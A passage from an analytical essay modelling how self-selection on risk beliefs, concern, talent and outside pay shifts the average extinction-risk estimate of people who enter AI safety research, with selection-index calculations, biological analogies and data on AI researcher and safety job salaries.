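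Each extra trait reduces the shift by less than the one before. A fifth equal trait, such as curiosity or having friends in the field, would lower ρ from 0.50 to 0.45 if it were unrelated to belief. Halving the shift again would take sixteen equal traits in total. A long list of reasons for entering a field is therefore not enough to show that belief had little effect.

The same result appears in animal breeding. *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection* (Young, 1961) compares choosing animals on a weighted score of several traits with choosing them on one trait at a time. For $n$ uncorrelated traits of equal importance, the total gain from the score is $\sqrt{n}$ times the gain from a single trait. That total is split equally among the $n$ traits, so each gains $1/\sqrt{n}$ of what it would have gained alone.

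Under the rule, a high value on one trait can make up for a low value on another. Breeders also use independent culling, in which an animal has to clear a separate bar on every trait. AI safety work could be partly like this, if employers reject everyone below some level of skill and nobody applies without some minimum of worry. Finney shows that, for $n$ equally important, uncorrelated traits, the best bars each admit the $n$th root of the total share. With four traits and 1% entering, each bar would admit about 32% of people, and the average risk estimate would rise by 1.13 standard deviations, compared with 1.33 under the index. Separate bars therefore reduce the shift by about 16% in this case, much less than adding the other traits does.

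### When belief counts for more or less than the other traits

Nothing guarantees that the four traits count equally. In general, let $c_1$ be belief's contribution to the index and $c_2$ to $c_k$ the contributions of the other traits. Each contribution is the trait's weight in the index multiplied by its standard deviation. For uncorrelated traits,

$$\rho = \frac{c_1}{\sqrt{c_1^2 + c_2^2 + \dots + c_k^2}}$$

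The square of ρ is belief's share of the variance in the index. With four equal traits, that share is a quarter, so ρ is one half. The table shows the results when belief has more or less weight than each of three other equally weighted traits. The last column assumes that 1% enter.

| Belief's contribution | Share of index variance (ρ²) | Correlation (ρ) | Mean shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
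| Belief alone | 100% | 1.00 | 2.67 |
| Twice each other trait | 57% | 0.76 | 2.01 |
| Equal to each other trait | 25% | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Half each other trait | 8% | 0.28 | 0.74 |

In the bottom row, belief accounts for only a thirteenth of the variation in the index, but entrants are still about three quarters of a standard deviation more worried than the population. When entry is this selective, even a minor reason for entering can noticeably shift entrants' average risk estimate.

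However, a trait that matters much less than belief reduces the shift very little, because the contributions are squared and the larger one dominates. Young's figures for two traits imply that when both matter equally, the average risk estimate moves 71% as far as it would if belief were the only trait. It moves 89% as far when belief matters twice as much as the other trait, and 95% as far when belief matters three times as much.

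Young also points out that these comparisons depend only on a trait's overall importance, not on its separate components. In job choice, a trait can therefore have a large weight but hardly affect who enters if people barely differ on it. If every candidate would lose about $50,000 by entering, pay could strongly discourage all of them without sorting them.

The choice formula in the previous section gave every logged trait a weight of 1, but equal weights don't make the traits' contributions equal. Suppose the standard deviations of the logs are 2.4 for risk estimates, 1.5 for concern, 0.7 for outside pay and 0.5 for comparative advantage. These numbers are made up, but people's estimates of extinction risk do seem to differ by larger factors than their salaries do. The formula then gives a ρ of 0.81, and belief dominates the choice even though four traits affect it. If people respond less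 than proportionally to probabilities, so that belief has a weight of one half, ρ falls to 0.57. Equal contributions are a convenient middle case, but we would need data to tell whether they are realistic.

### What the shift means in probabilities

Shifts in log-odds are hard to picture, so this example uses a population with a median risk estimate of 5% and a σ of 2.4, values chosen with surveys of AI researchers in mind. The median corresponds to log-odds of −2.94, and about two thirds of the population give estimates between 0.5% and 37%.

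If 1% enter on belief alone, the mean shift is 2.4 × 1 × 2.67, or about 6.40. Adding that to −2.94 gives an average log-odds of 3.45, or a probability of 97%. The least worried entrant would put the risk at 93%. With four equal traits, the shift is 3.20 and the average log-odds is 0.25, or a probability of 56%.

A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Selection on belief alone multiplies those odds by about 600. Selection on four equal traits shifts the log-odds half as far, so it multiplies the odds by the square root of 600, or about 24.5.

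The table gives the probability at the entrants' average log-odds for other entry shares. The last three columns each have four traits.

| Share who enter | Belief alone | Belief counts twice as much as each other trait | All four equal | Belief counts half as much as each other trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| 5% | 88% | 69% | 38% | 17% |
| 1% | 97% | 87% | 56% | 24% |
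| 0.1% | 99% | 96% | 75% | 33% |

If 1% of people enter the field, the typical entrant's risk estimate could be anywhere from 24% to 97%, depending on how much belief matters in the decision to enter. So we can't tell how much of AI safety researchers' worry is due to selection just from knowing that they chose their field or that few people do.

These percentages are converted from average log-odds, so they differ from the average of the probabilities people would give. If one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 50%, their average probability is 25.5%, but their average log-odds corresponds to about 9%. High estimates raise the average probability much more. In the illustrative population, the median estimate is 5% while the average probability is about 16%. Among entrants selected on four equal traits, the average probability is about 54%, slightly below the 56% at their average log-odds.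 A comparison between researchers and the population needs the same kind of average for both groups. Comparing the researchers' average of 54% with the population's median of 5% would exaggerate the gap.

Entrants' estimates would also vary widely around the typical 56%. With four equal traits, their standard deviation would be about 2.1 in log-odds, nearly as large as the population's 2.4, compared with about 0.75 under selection on belief alone. Roughly two thirds of the entrants would give estimates between 13% and 91%, and about one in fifteen would be less worried than the population's median person.

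The high percentages depend heavily on σ. If σ were 1.2 instead of 2.4 and everything else stayed the same, selecting 1% on four equal traits would bring the typical entrant's risk estimate to only 21%. Selecting on belief alone would bring it to 56%, the same estimate that four equal traits produced when σ was 2.4.

Changing σ can also change ρ, because a trait has less influence on who enters when people differ less on it. With the made-up spreads for the other three traits and a weight of 1 on each, halving σ from 2.4 to 1.2 would lower ρ from 0.81 to 0.57. The mean shift in log-odds would then fall by nearly two thirds, from 5.2 to 1.8.

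## What changes when the traits are correlated?

The calculations so far assumed that a person's risk estimate is unrelated to their talent, concern or outside pay, which is probably not quite true. For example, someone who cares a lot about future generations has more reason to read about human extinction, and may come away more worried. Correlations like this can increase or reduce the shift in the average risk estimate among entrants. They can also shift the average when belief has no influence on who enters, and in some cases they shift it downwards.

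As long as the traits are jointly normal, the mean shift is still σ × ρ × λ. Correlations between the traits affect only ρ, the correlation between belief and the entry index. Its general formula is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, V)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_V}$$

where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_V$ are the standard deviations of the risk estimate $x$ (in log-odds) and the entry index $V$.

To see where the correlations come in, take the index of four equally weighted traits again. With $B$ for belief, $A$ for comparative advantage, $C$ for concern and $W$ for outside pay, all in standard deviations, it is

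$$V = B + A + C - W$$

If $r$ is the population correlation between two traits, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(B, V) = 1 + r_{BA} + r_{BC} - r_{BW}$$

$$\sigma_V^2 = 4 + 2\,(r_{BA} + r_{BC} + r_{AC} - r_{BW} - r_{AW} - r_{CW})$$

The covariance is how many points higher the index is, on average, for someone whose risk estimate is one standard deviation higher. Of the six correlations, only those between belief and another trait affect it. All six affect the spread of the index, so a correlation between two traits that are unrelated to belief can still change how far the average belief shifts.

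### Cases with a single correlation

Each row of the table assumes that 1% of people enter and that all correlations except the one listed are zero. The last column converts the shift into a probability for the same illustrative population as before, which has a median risk estimate of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.4 in log-odds.

| Correlation in the population | Covariance of belief with index | Spread of index (σ_V) | ρ | Mean shift in standard deviations | Typical entrant's estimate |
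|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 56% |
| Belief and concern, +0.4 | 1.4 | 2.19 | 0.64 | 1.70 | 76% |
| Belief and outside pay, +0.4 | 0.6 | 1.79 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 31% |
| Belief and outside pay, −0.4 | 1.4 | 2.19 | 0.64 | 1.70 | 76% |
| Comparative advantage and outside pay, +0.5 | 1.0 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 1.54 | 68% |
| Comparative advantage and outside pay, −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 1.19 | 48% |

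Suppose belief and concern correlate at 0.4. Someone whose belief is one standard deviation above average will then typically have concern 0.4 standard deviations above average, which raises their index by 1.4 points instead of 1. People who clear the bar tend to be high in both. The shift grows by 28%, less than the 40% increase in the covariance, because the index also varies more, which makes a one-point lead a smaller advantage.

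If worried people have better-paid alternatives, the higher pay offsets part of their motive to enter. With a correlation of +0.4 between belief and outside pay, someone one standard deviation more worried also has, on average, 0.4 standard deviations more pay to lose. Their index is therefore only 0.6 points higher, and the shift falls by a third. If worried people instead have lower outside pay, the result is the same as when they are more concerned, because both raise the index.

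In the last two rows, neither comparative advantage nor outside pay is correlated with belief, so a standard deviation of extra worry still adds exactly one point to the index. But when the two traits correlate positively with each other, the people best suited to safety research are also those who would give up the most money, so the two considerations partly cancel. They then do less to separate entrants from everyone else, and belief accounts for a third of the variance in the index instead of a quarter. If the correlation were perfect, they would cancel completely, only belief and concern would matter, and the shift would be 1.88. When the correlation is negative, some people have both a talent for safety research and little to lose by doing it. Those people enter whatever they believe, and belief's share of the variance drops to a fifth.

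### When belief has no influence on who enters

Suppose nobody considers their risk estimate when choosing a job. People enter AI safety work because they are good at it, care about preventing harm and have little pay to lose. The index is then $A + C - W$, with a variance of 3. If belief correlates at 0.4 with concern, its covariance with the index is 0.4, so ρ is 0.4/√3, or 0.23, and the average belief among entrants is still 0.62 standard deviations above the population average. In the illustrative population, the typical entrant would put the risk at 19% and the typical person at 5%.

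That is nearly half the shift that occurs when belief counts as much as each of the other traits and correlates with none of them. A journalist who found that AI safety researchers were more worried than other people might conclude that worry had led them into the field, but in this example worry had no effect on who entered. Any trait that helps people enter the field and correlates with a higher risk estimate would produce the same pattern, including having friends who already work on AI safety.

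Botanists have the same problem with stored seeds. They freeze seeds for decades and then grow them beside their descendants to measure how a species has evolved. Some seeds die in storage, and *Detecting the "invisible fraction" bias in resurrection experiments* (Weis, 2017) calculates how much this can distort the comparison. Flowering date can't itself affect whether a seed survives, but if the genes that delay flowering also tend to make seeds hardier, the survivors will flower later than the original batch would have. In the worst case Weis considers, where 95% of the seeds die and the two traits correlate perfectly, the average flowering date is off by 2 standard deviations.

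The bias depends on why the seeds die as well as how many die. Weis also considers batches in which half the seeds die. Selection on the seed trait has a strength of about 0.80 standard deviations if survival depends almost entirely on that trait, but only about 0.05 if most deaths happen for unrelated reasons. Likewise, if people mostly got into AI safety through unrelated accidents, such as which professor had a vacancy, the average risk estimate would hardly shift, even if belief and concern were strongly correlated.

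More often, selection shifts a trait partly by acting on it directly and partly by acting on traits correlated with it. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, gave biologists the standard method for separating the two effects. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, writes the total shift in a trait as a sum. The first term is the direct effect of selection on the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. Each other trait adds a term, which is the direct effect of selection on that other trait multiplied by its covariance with the first. When belief and concern correlate at 0.4 and all four traits count equally, 1.22 of the 1.70 standard deviations by which belief shifts come from selection on belief and 0.49 from selection on concern.

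In some animals, selection on one trait accounts for a larger share of the change in a correlated trait. Holsinger describes a study of garter snakes in northern California, which have more vertebrae inland than near the coast. Selection on the number of body vertebrae accounted for an estimated 49% of the difference in tail vertebrae. The estimate assumes that selection produced the whole difference between the two regions, although isolated populations also diverge by chance.

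### When entrants are less worried than average

Suppose belief again counts as much as the other traits, but correlates at −0.6 with concern and +0.5 with outside pay. The people who think AI is dangerous are then mostly well-paid engineers who don't care much about strangers, and the most caring people are mostly sceptics. Someone whose belief is one standard deviation above average gains 1 point on the index from belief but loses 0.6 for lower concern and 0.5 for higher outside pay, which leaves their index 0.1 points below average.

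The index has a variance of 1.8 in this case, so ρ is about −0.07 and the mean shift is about −0.2 standard deviations. Entrants are slightly less worried than the population, with a typical estimate of about 3%. Selection on belief alone would raise the average by about 2 standard deviations, but selection on concern lowers it by 1.2 and selection on pay by another 1.0. Among people with the same talent, concern and outside pay, the more worried are still more likely to enter.

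Holsinger gives an example from nature that comes close to a reversal. After a storm, biologists collected 94 bugs along the shore of Lake Michigan, 39 of them alive. Among bugs that were otherwise the same size, an extra standard deviation in the size of the thorax (the middle section of the body) raised the chance of survival by about 58% of the average survival rate. But the survivors' thoraxes were on average 0.06 standard deviations smaller than the whole group's.

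Bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have large wings, which greatly reduced survival. The correlation between the two traits was 0.71 and the direct effect of wing size was −0.74, so wing size contributed about −0.53 to the change in thorax size. That cancelled almost all of the 0.58 from the direct effect of thorax size, and the bugs' other two measurements brought the total just below zero, though not by a statistically significant amount. The bugs are therefore good evidence that correlated traits can cancel a strong direct effect, but only weak evidence that they can reverse one.

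With four equally weighted traits, a single correlation can't make the shift negative. Belief would need a correlation below −1 with concern or above +1 with outside pay, and neither is possible. The shift can turn negative more easily when people give less weight to their risk estimates. If belief had half the weight of each other trait, a correlation of −0.6 with concern would make the shift −0.16.

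### Berkson's paradox

Even if belief and concern are unrelated in the population, selection makes them negatively correlated among the people who enter the field. This is Berkson's paradox, which the statistician Joseph Berkson described in hospital patients in 1946.

Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, illustrate selection bias with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one of them lands heads. The coins don't influence each other, but someone who hears the bell and sees that one coin landed tails knows that the other landed heads. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits students who are good at their studies, at sport or at both. Among its students, the athletes will tend to be weaker academically, even if sporting and academic ability are unrelated among applicants.

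Someone with a low risk estimate needs other strong reasons to enter AI safety. With four equal, uncorrelated traits and a 1% entry share, entrants whose risk estimate equals the population mean are on average about 1.73 standard deviations above the mean on each of the other traits (below it for outside pay). Entrants whose risk estimate is two standard deviations above the mean didn't need as much talent or concern to enter, so they are on average only about 1.13 standard deviations from the mean on each of the other traits, in the same directions.

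To find the size of the correlation, we need to know how much selection narrows the spread of the index. Song, Benonisdottir and colleagues (2025), in *Participation bias in the estimation of heritability and genetic correlation*, give the fraction of the variance that disappears, which they call ξ. They use it to study volunteers for medical research, but the formula applies to any normal trait with a cut-off. In the notation used here it is

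$$\xi = \lambda(\lambda - z)$$

At a 1% entry share, λ is 2.67 and $z$ is 2.33, so ξ is about 0.90. Entrants differ from one another on the index only a tenth as much as the population does, measured by variance. For two traits with a population correlation of $r$ and correlations of $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ with the index, the correlation among entrants is

$$\frac{r - \rho_1\rho_2\,\xi}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_1^2\,\xi)(1 - \rho_2^2\,\xi)}}$$

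With four equal, uncorrelated traits, $r$ is 0 and both ρs are one half. The numerator is −0.25 × 0.90, or about −0.226, and the denominator is 1 − 0.226, or 0.774, so the correlation among entrants is about −0.29. It is already −0.26 when 10% of people enter, and it approaches but never goes past −1/3 as the entry share shrinks. At that limit, all entrants have practically the same index, so an extra point of belief has to come with one point less in total from the three other traits, or a third of a point each on average.

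High outside pay discourages people from entering, so its correlation with belief among entrants has the opposite sign, +0.29. The people who gave up the most money to work on AI safety would tend to be the most worried, even though pay and worry were unrelated before anyone entered.

Munafò and colleagues found a real example of this pattern in a long-running British study of mothers and their children. Researchers had picked 1,018 mother-child pairs for a smaller study because they had DNA samples from several dates. Mothers with degrees were more likely to be included, and mothers who had smoked were less likely. In the full study, a genetic score for smoking had no clear relation to whether a mother had a degree. In the smaller one, each standard deviation increase in the score went with about 20% higher odds of having a degree, though the plausible range is wide, from 2% to 41%. Smoking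 had the same role as outside pay because it made a mother less likely to be included, so those included despite smoking were more likely to have a degree.

Selection can also hide a correlation that exists in the population. If belief and concern correlate at 0.4 in the population and all four traits count equally, their correlation among entrants is only about 0.05. A survey of AI safety researchers would show almost no connection between how worried they are and how much they care about the future, even though that connection had raised the field's average risk estimate by more than a third of a standard deviation. Song and colleagues found a milder version in UK Biobank, a health database that only about 5.5% of invitees joined. The estimated genetic correlation between smoking and taking part was −0.10 before they corrected for who volunteered and −0.26 after.

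The correlations in the formulas for ρ must therefore come from the whole population, because correlations from a survey of the field would give the wrong answer. The negative correlation also provides a test of the model, if the same traits can be measured outside the field.

### Which correlations are likely?

Belief and concern probably correlate positively, mainly because people look into what they care about. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes how longtermists, who consider improving the far future a key moral priority, increasingly defend that view by pointing to threats to humanity's existence. Many of them think AI is the largest such threat this century. Belief could also lead to concern, since someone who becomes convinced that extinction is likely may start to think about the generations who would never be born. But someone who stops believing in the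 danger can still value those generations just as much, even though they would have less reason to work on AI.

*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* studied members of the effective altruism movement, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. It found that their agreement with certain philosophical ideas was related to how highly they prioritised AI risk. That fits a positive correlation between the traits, but how highly a person prioritises AI risk already combines how likely they think the harm is with how much they care about it. Members also chose to join the movement, perhaps because of both traits, so Berkson's paradox may apply to them too.

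Caring people can also have reasons to worry less about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the arguments people give about AI risk, includes five speakers who thought that other catastrophic threats were more serious and should get resources first. Someone who cares a lot about humanity could reasonably focus on one of those threats and give a low estimate of AI risk. One speaker argued that future artificial beings would value the long-term future more than humans do, because designers or selection would make them maximise their descendants. A person who accepted that might welcome AI because they care enormously about the far future.

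Other people care about harm from AI but don't expect extinction. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, people who worry about AI's present-day harms and doubt that human-level AI is near often call themselves AI ethicists. They would be unlikely to attend the kind of summit where that survey took place. They lower the correlation between concern and the extinction estimate, and a survey of people who identify with AI safety would miss most of them.

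The sign of the correlation between belief and outside pay is harder to guess. People who expect AI to transform the world have a reason to learn how to build it, and the companies building it pay very well. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about AI that speeds up its own development. Those at leading companies took the more explosive scenarios more seriously than academics did, and some said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the companies. One academic said that raising such ideas at a university could get a person dismissed as a crackpot. If people who believe in powerful AI also tend to fear it, many worried people would have a large salary to lose.

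However, the interviews were about how fast AI might improve, and someone can expect rapid progress without expecting a disaster. The researchers were also not a random sample, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Company staff may have come to expect rapid progress after joining. Several described the effect of watching progress from the inside, while sceptics pointed out that companies with investors to please have a motive to exaggerate.

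Belief in AI risk and pay could be negatively correlated, because people are uncomfortable believing that their own well-paid work endangers everybody. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey in which AI experts rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. Fewer than twenty of the respondents worked in industry, so the gap between them and the academics could easily be chance. The gap between safety researchers and the rest is much larger, but the respondents had already entered their fields, so the survey can't show how belief and pay were related beforehand.

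If belief correlated at +0.4 with both concern and outside pay, the two effects would cancel. Someone more worried than average would gain as much on the index from their extra concern as they lost from their higher outside pay, so the shift would be 1.33, the same as with no correlations. Entrants would be less worried than the population only if belief also had a strong negative correlation with concern. That seems unlikely if belief matters as much as the other traits, but less so if it hardly matters.

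Belief may also correlate with comparative advantage, which would affect the shift in the same way as a correlation with concern. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. Field found that experts who knew this idea were less likely to think the risks overstated. Knowing such ideas probably makes a person more useful in safety research. But the most worried experts were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, which much of that research requires. The job itself could also explain both differences, since safety researchers spend their working hours reading about safety.

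The correlation between comparative advantage and outside pay could be positive or negative. It could be positive because a person who has trained the largest models may be especially valuable to a safety team that lacks such experience, and their employer will pay a lot to keep them. It could be negative because someone who is exceptionally good at the alternative job has less comparative advantage in safety research and, if companies pay their stars disproportionately well, more to lose by leaving. Uncertainty about this correlation matters less than uncertainty about the correlations involving belief, which change the mean shift by more.

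## How does outside pay affect the beliefs of those who enter?

The programmer in the earlier example would give up $50,000 a year to do safety work if she put the risk above 6.25%. If her alternative job paid another $50,000, this cut-off would double to 12.5%. If a safety employer matched her alternative salary, she would take the safety job even if she thought the risk was tiny.

High salaries elsewhere leave AI safety with only very worried people if outside pay rises by the same proportion for everyone and belief in AI risk is one of the things that draws people to the field. If pay rises much more for some people than for others, belief has less influence on who enters. The effect also depends on whether the people with the biggest offers are more or less worried than everyone else.

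### When everyone's outside pay rises

Raising everyone's outside pay by the same proportion lowers everyone's entry index by the same amount. Their ranking doesn't change, so σ and ρ stay the same, but fewer people clear the threshold. Of the three factors in the mean shift, only the selection intensity λ changes.

With four equal, uncorrelated traits, ρ is 0.5. If the log of outside pay has a standard deviation of 0.7 and 1% of people enter, doubling everyone's outside pay cuts entry to about 0.24%. The mean shift in entrants' beliefs then rises from 1.33 to 1.56 standard deviations. In the illustrative population, where the median estimate is 5%, the typical entrant's estimate rises from 56% to 69%.

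Better-paid safety jobs have the opposite effect. If higher safety salaries cut everyone's pay sacrifice by about 60%, the field would grow from 1% to 5% of the population. Newcomers would make up four fifths of the field, and their beliefs would average only 0.96 standard deviations above the population mean. The field's average would therefore fall from 1.33 to 1.03 standard deviations above that mean, and the typical researcher would put the risk at 38%. Someone comparing surveys from before and after might conclude that safety researchers had become less worried, although nobody had changed their mind.

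Economists use the term marginal entrants for the people closest to the threshold, whom a small change in pay would attract or drive away. A marginal entrant's index is $z$, so by the straight-line rule their expected risk estimate is ρz standard deviations above the population average. For the average entrant, it is ρλ standard deviations above. Entrants are the people whose index is above $z$, so their average index, λ, is larger than $z$. The marginal entrant is therefore less worried than the average one whenever ρ is positive.

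| Share who enter | Marginal entrant (standard deviations) | Average entrant (standard deviations) | Marginal entrant's typical estimate | Average entrant's typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.88 | 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 0.82 | 1.03 | 27% | 38% |
| 1% | 1.16 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 1.55 | 1.68 | 68% | 75% |

Marginal entrants are, on average, modestly less worried than the average entrant, but individuals vary a lot. At a 1% entry share, about 42% of marginal entrants are more worried than the average entrant, and they are marginal only because they have less talent for the work, less concern or more pay to lose. An employer who raised salaries would therefore attract many very worried people along with the less worried ones.

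If ρ were negative, all of this would reverse, and higher outside pay would lower the average level of worry in the field. If ρ were zero, pay would change the size of the field but not its average belief.

### When outside pay becomes more unequal

Now suppose the differences in outside pay double, while 1% of people still enter. Outside pay then contributes twice as much to the index as each of the other three traits. The standard deviation of the index rises from 2 to √(1 + 1 + 1 + 4), or about 2.65. As a result, ρ falls from 0.50 to 0.38, and the mean shift falls from 1.33 to about 1.01.

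| Spread of log outside pay | ρ | Mean shift in standard deviations | Typical entrant's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same outside pay | 0.58 | 1.54 | 68% |
| Equal to each other trait | 0.50 | 1.33 | 56% |
| Twice as wide | 0.38 | 1.01 | 37% |
| Three times as wide | 0.29 | 0.77 | 25% |

When the spread of outside pay doubles, entrants' outside pay goes from 1.33 to about 2.0 standard deviations below average. These people give up unusually little pay by entering the field, so they don't need to be very worried about AI risk to enter.

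If the spread doubles, the typical pay sacrifice has to rise nearly threefold to keep entry at 1%. If the typical sacrifice stayed the same, 3.9% of people would enter, because many more people would give up very little pay by entering. The larger field and the weaker correlation would both lower the average, and the shift would be only 0.82.

A flat raise in safety salaries also widens the differences, at least in logs. If every safety job paid $60,000 more, a sacrifice of $100,000 would fall by 60%, but a sacrifice of $1 million would fall by only 6%. Anyone whose sacrifice was below $60,000 would now earn more by doing safety work, and would enter whatever they believed.

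### When the best-paid people hold different beliefs

Imagine 100 safety researchers, 30 of whom have skills that large AI companies want. Those 30 put the risk at 50% and the other 70 put it at 20%, so the average is 29%. If the companies double their offers and 20 of the 30 leave, the average among the remaining researchers falls to about 24%. If the 30 had put the risk at 10% instead, the same departures would have raised the average from 17% to about 19%.

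In the model, the effect of outside pay on entrants' beliefs depends on the correlation between belief and outside pay across the population. The previous section gave the effect of this correlation when pay varies as much as the other traits. The effect is much larger when pay is more unequal. In the next table, the four traits are otherwise equal and uncorrelated, and 1% of the population enters.

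| Correlation of belief with outside pay | Mean shift, equal spread | Mean shift, pay spread doubled |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1.70 | 1.64 |
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| +0.4 | 0.89 | 0.23 |

If worried people tend to have lower outside pay, doubling the spread of outside pay hardly changes entrants' beliefs, because sorting on pay brings in worried people almost as effectively as sorting on belief. If worried people tend to have higher outside pay, doubling the spread removes about three quarters of the shift in entrants' beliefs. In the illustrative population, the typical entrant's estimate of the risk would drop from 31% to 8%.

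If all four traits have equal spreads, no single correlation could make entrants less worried than average. Doubling the spread of outside pay changes this, and a correlation above +0.5 between belief and outside pay then makes entrants less worried than average. At +0.6 the shift in belief is about −0.25, and the typical entrant would put the risk at roughly 3%. The uncertain sign of this correlation therefore matters more in a labour market with superstar salaries than in an ordinary one.

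### What AI researchers earn

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked academic papers to US Census employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. In 2015 dollars, the threshold for the top 1% of earnings in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while at universities it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. This gap grew fivefold, while the gap for scientists in general grew by 75%. The true gap is probably wider, because the records miss unexercised stock options.

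Typical pay changed much less. Men doing AI research in industry earned about $120,000 a year in the 2000s and $158,000 in the 2010s, while pay for men at universities fell from $99,000 to $93,000. For women, industry pay rose from $88,000 to $113,000 and university pay fell from $79,000 to $77,000.

We can't infer what a given academic would gain by leaving from average pay in academia and industry, because those who leave may differ from those who stay, just as Roy's hunters may differ from his fishers. Akcigit and colleagues got closer by comparing academics who moved to industry with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year. Those who went to industry ended up earning 63% more relative to those who changed universities. Among scientists in general, the figure was 23%. But people with good offers are more likely to accept them, so an academic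 who stayed would probably have gained less than 63% by leaving.

If we treat men's pay in industry as typical, these figures suggest that the standard deviation of log pay rose from roughly 0.7 to roughly 1.1. This estimate assumes a bell curve, on which someone at the top 1% mark is 2.33 standard deviations above average. If nothing else had changed and 1% still entered, this wider spread would have lowered the mean shift from 1.33 to about 1.14.

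The typical sacrifice also rose. For a man choosing between a university and a company, the pay gap roughly tripled, from $21,000 to $65,000. Adding both this rise and the greater inequality in pay to the model with four equal traits shrinks the field from 1% to about 0.37% of the population. The shift in belief only falls from 1.33 to 1.28, because the effects of higher pay and more unequal pay nearly cancel.

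This calculation depends on many assumptions, including that safety work pays the same as a university and that pay is unrelated to belief. But it shows that a large change in AI salaries need not cause a large change in the field's average risk estimate.

The biggest offers came after the Census data. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a review of the 2025 hiring contest, describes Meta packages worth as much as $300 million over four years. It cites Wall Street Journal reports that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta package with $1.5 billion in bonuses but joined Meta a few months later, and that OpenAI gave retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, mention a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher.

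When an offer is as large as $300 million over four years, a person's risk estimate hardly affects whether they accept it. With the made-up numbers from earlier, the programmer would value a year of her safety work at only $800,000 even if she were certain of disaster. The offer is worth $75 million a year, so to turn it down she would need that certainty and about 94 times as much concern or comparative advantage.

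Very few people get such an offer, though, so the offers themselves can't have changed the field's average belief much. They may have had more effect through the expectations of people who hope to get one.

### What safety jobs pay

Some safety jobs now pay about as well as competing work. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), advertised in March, offers $350,000 to $500,000 a year. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* offers $250,000 to $445,000 plus equity. A third advertisement, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), lists a salary of $350,000 on a job board where the median for research engineers is $300,000. That median comes from only 89 advertised salaries across all sorts of employers, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest that safety work pays less.

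Nonprofits can come close to AI companies on salary. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help and whether they could escape human control. According to METR's *Careers* page, its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI labs. In 2026, METR advertised a research job at $250,000 to $450,000, and possibly much more for exceptional people. In an older advertisement, from when AI companies were just starting to publish safety policies, METR offered $158,000 to $276,000. Both ends of the 2026 range are about 60% higher, though the jobs may not be the same.

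Nonprofits can't give employees shares, which at a fast-growing AI company can be worth more than the salary. Someone who picks METR over OpenAI may therefore give up little pay this year but much more in later years. Government jobs usually follow public pay scales, so taking one probably means giving up even more.

For a researcher who could join either the safety team or another team at the same company, $w$ may be close to zero, in which case belief hardly affects the choice. Who joins the safety team then depends more on whom the company hires and what work people enjoy. In its advertisement, for instance, OpenAI promises research that staff can publish, and a scientist could move to a safety team for that reason alone.

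All else equal, the spread of well-paid safety jobs should therefore have lowered the field's average risk estimate. It also means that AI safety researchers have given up very different amounts of money to do this work. We can infer much less about the beliefs of a lab employee who chose between two equally paid teams than about those of someone who left a $1 million job for a university.

### Three experiments on pay and motivation

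No published experiment seems to have changed the pay of AI safety jobs and measured the risk estimates of the people who applied. The nearest evidence comes from recruitment for public-service jobs in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia, where economists changed what applicants heard about pay or career prospects, then measured how much the applicants cared about helping others. This measure is closer to concern than to belief, but the two work the same way in the model. If concern is unrelated to the other traits, better pay should bring in people who care less on average.

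In a hiring experiment in Mexico, higher pay attracted applicants who scored higher on motivation for public service. In 2011 the government was hiring 350 people to improve public services in some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, randomly varied the salary announced at recruitment sites. It was 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. According to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, applicants at the higher-paying sites had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. They scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test and 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of motivation for public service.

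The higher salary attracted people with better alternatives who were, if anything, slightly more motivated. In the Roy model's terms, this is probably because motivation and outside pay were positively correlated among potential applicants.

In Uganda, advertising higher pay for a job drove motivated people away. BRAC, a large development charity, was hiring women to visit households in their own villages, give basic health care and sell products such as soap and salt for a small profit. Workers' earnings varied widely, so Deserranno (2015), in *Essays in Development Economics*, could truthfully advertise the same job, on identical terms, in three ways across 315 villages. One leaflet gave the highest earnings among existing workers (200,000 shillings a month), another the average (30,000) and another the lowest (7,000).

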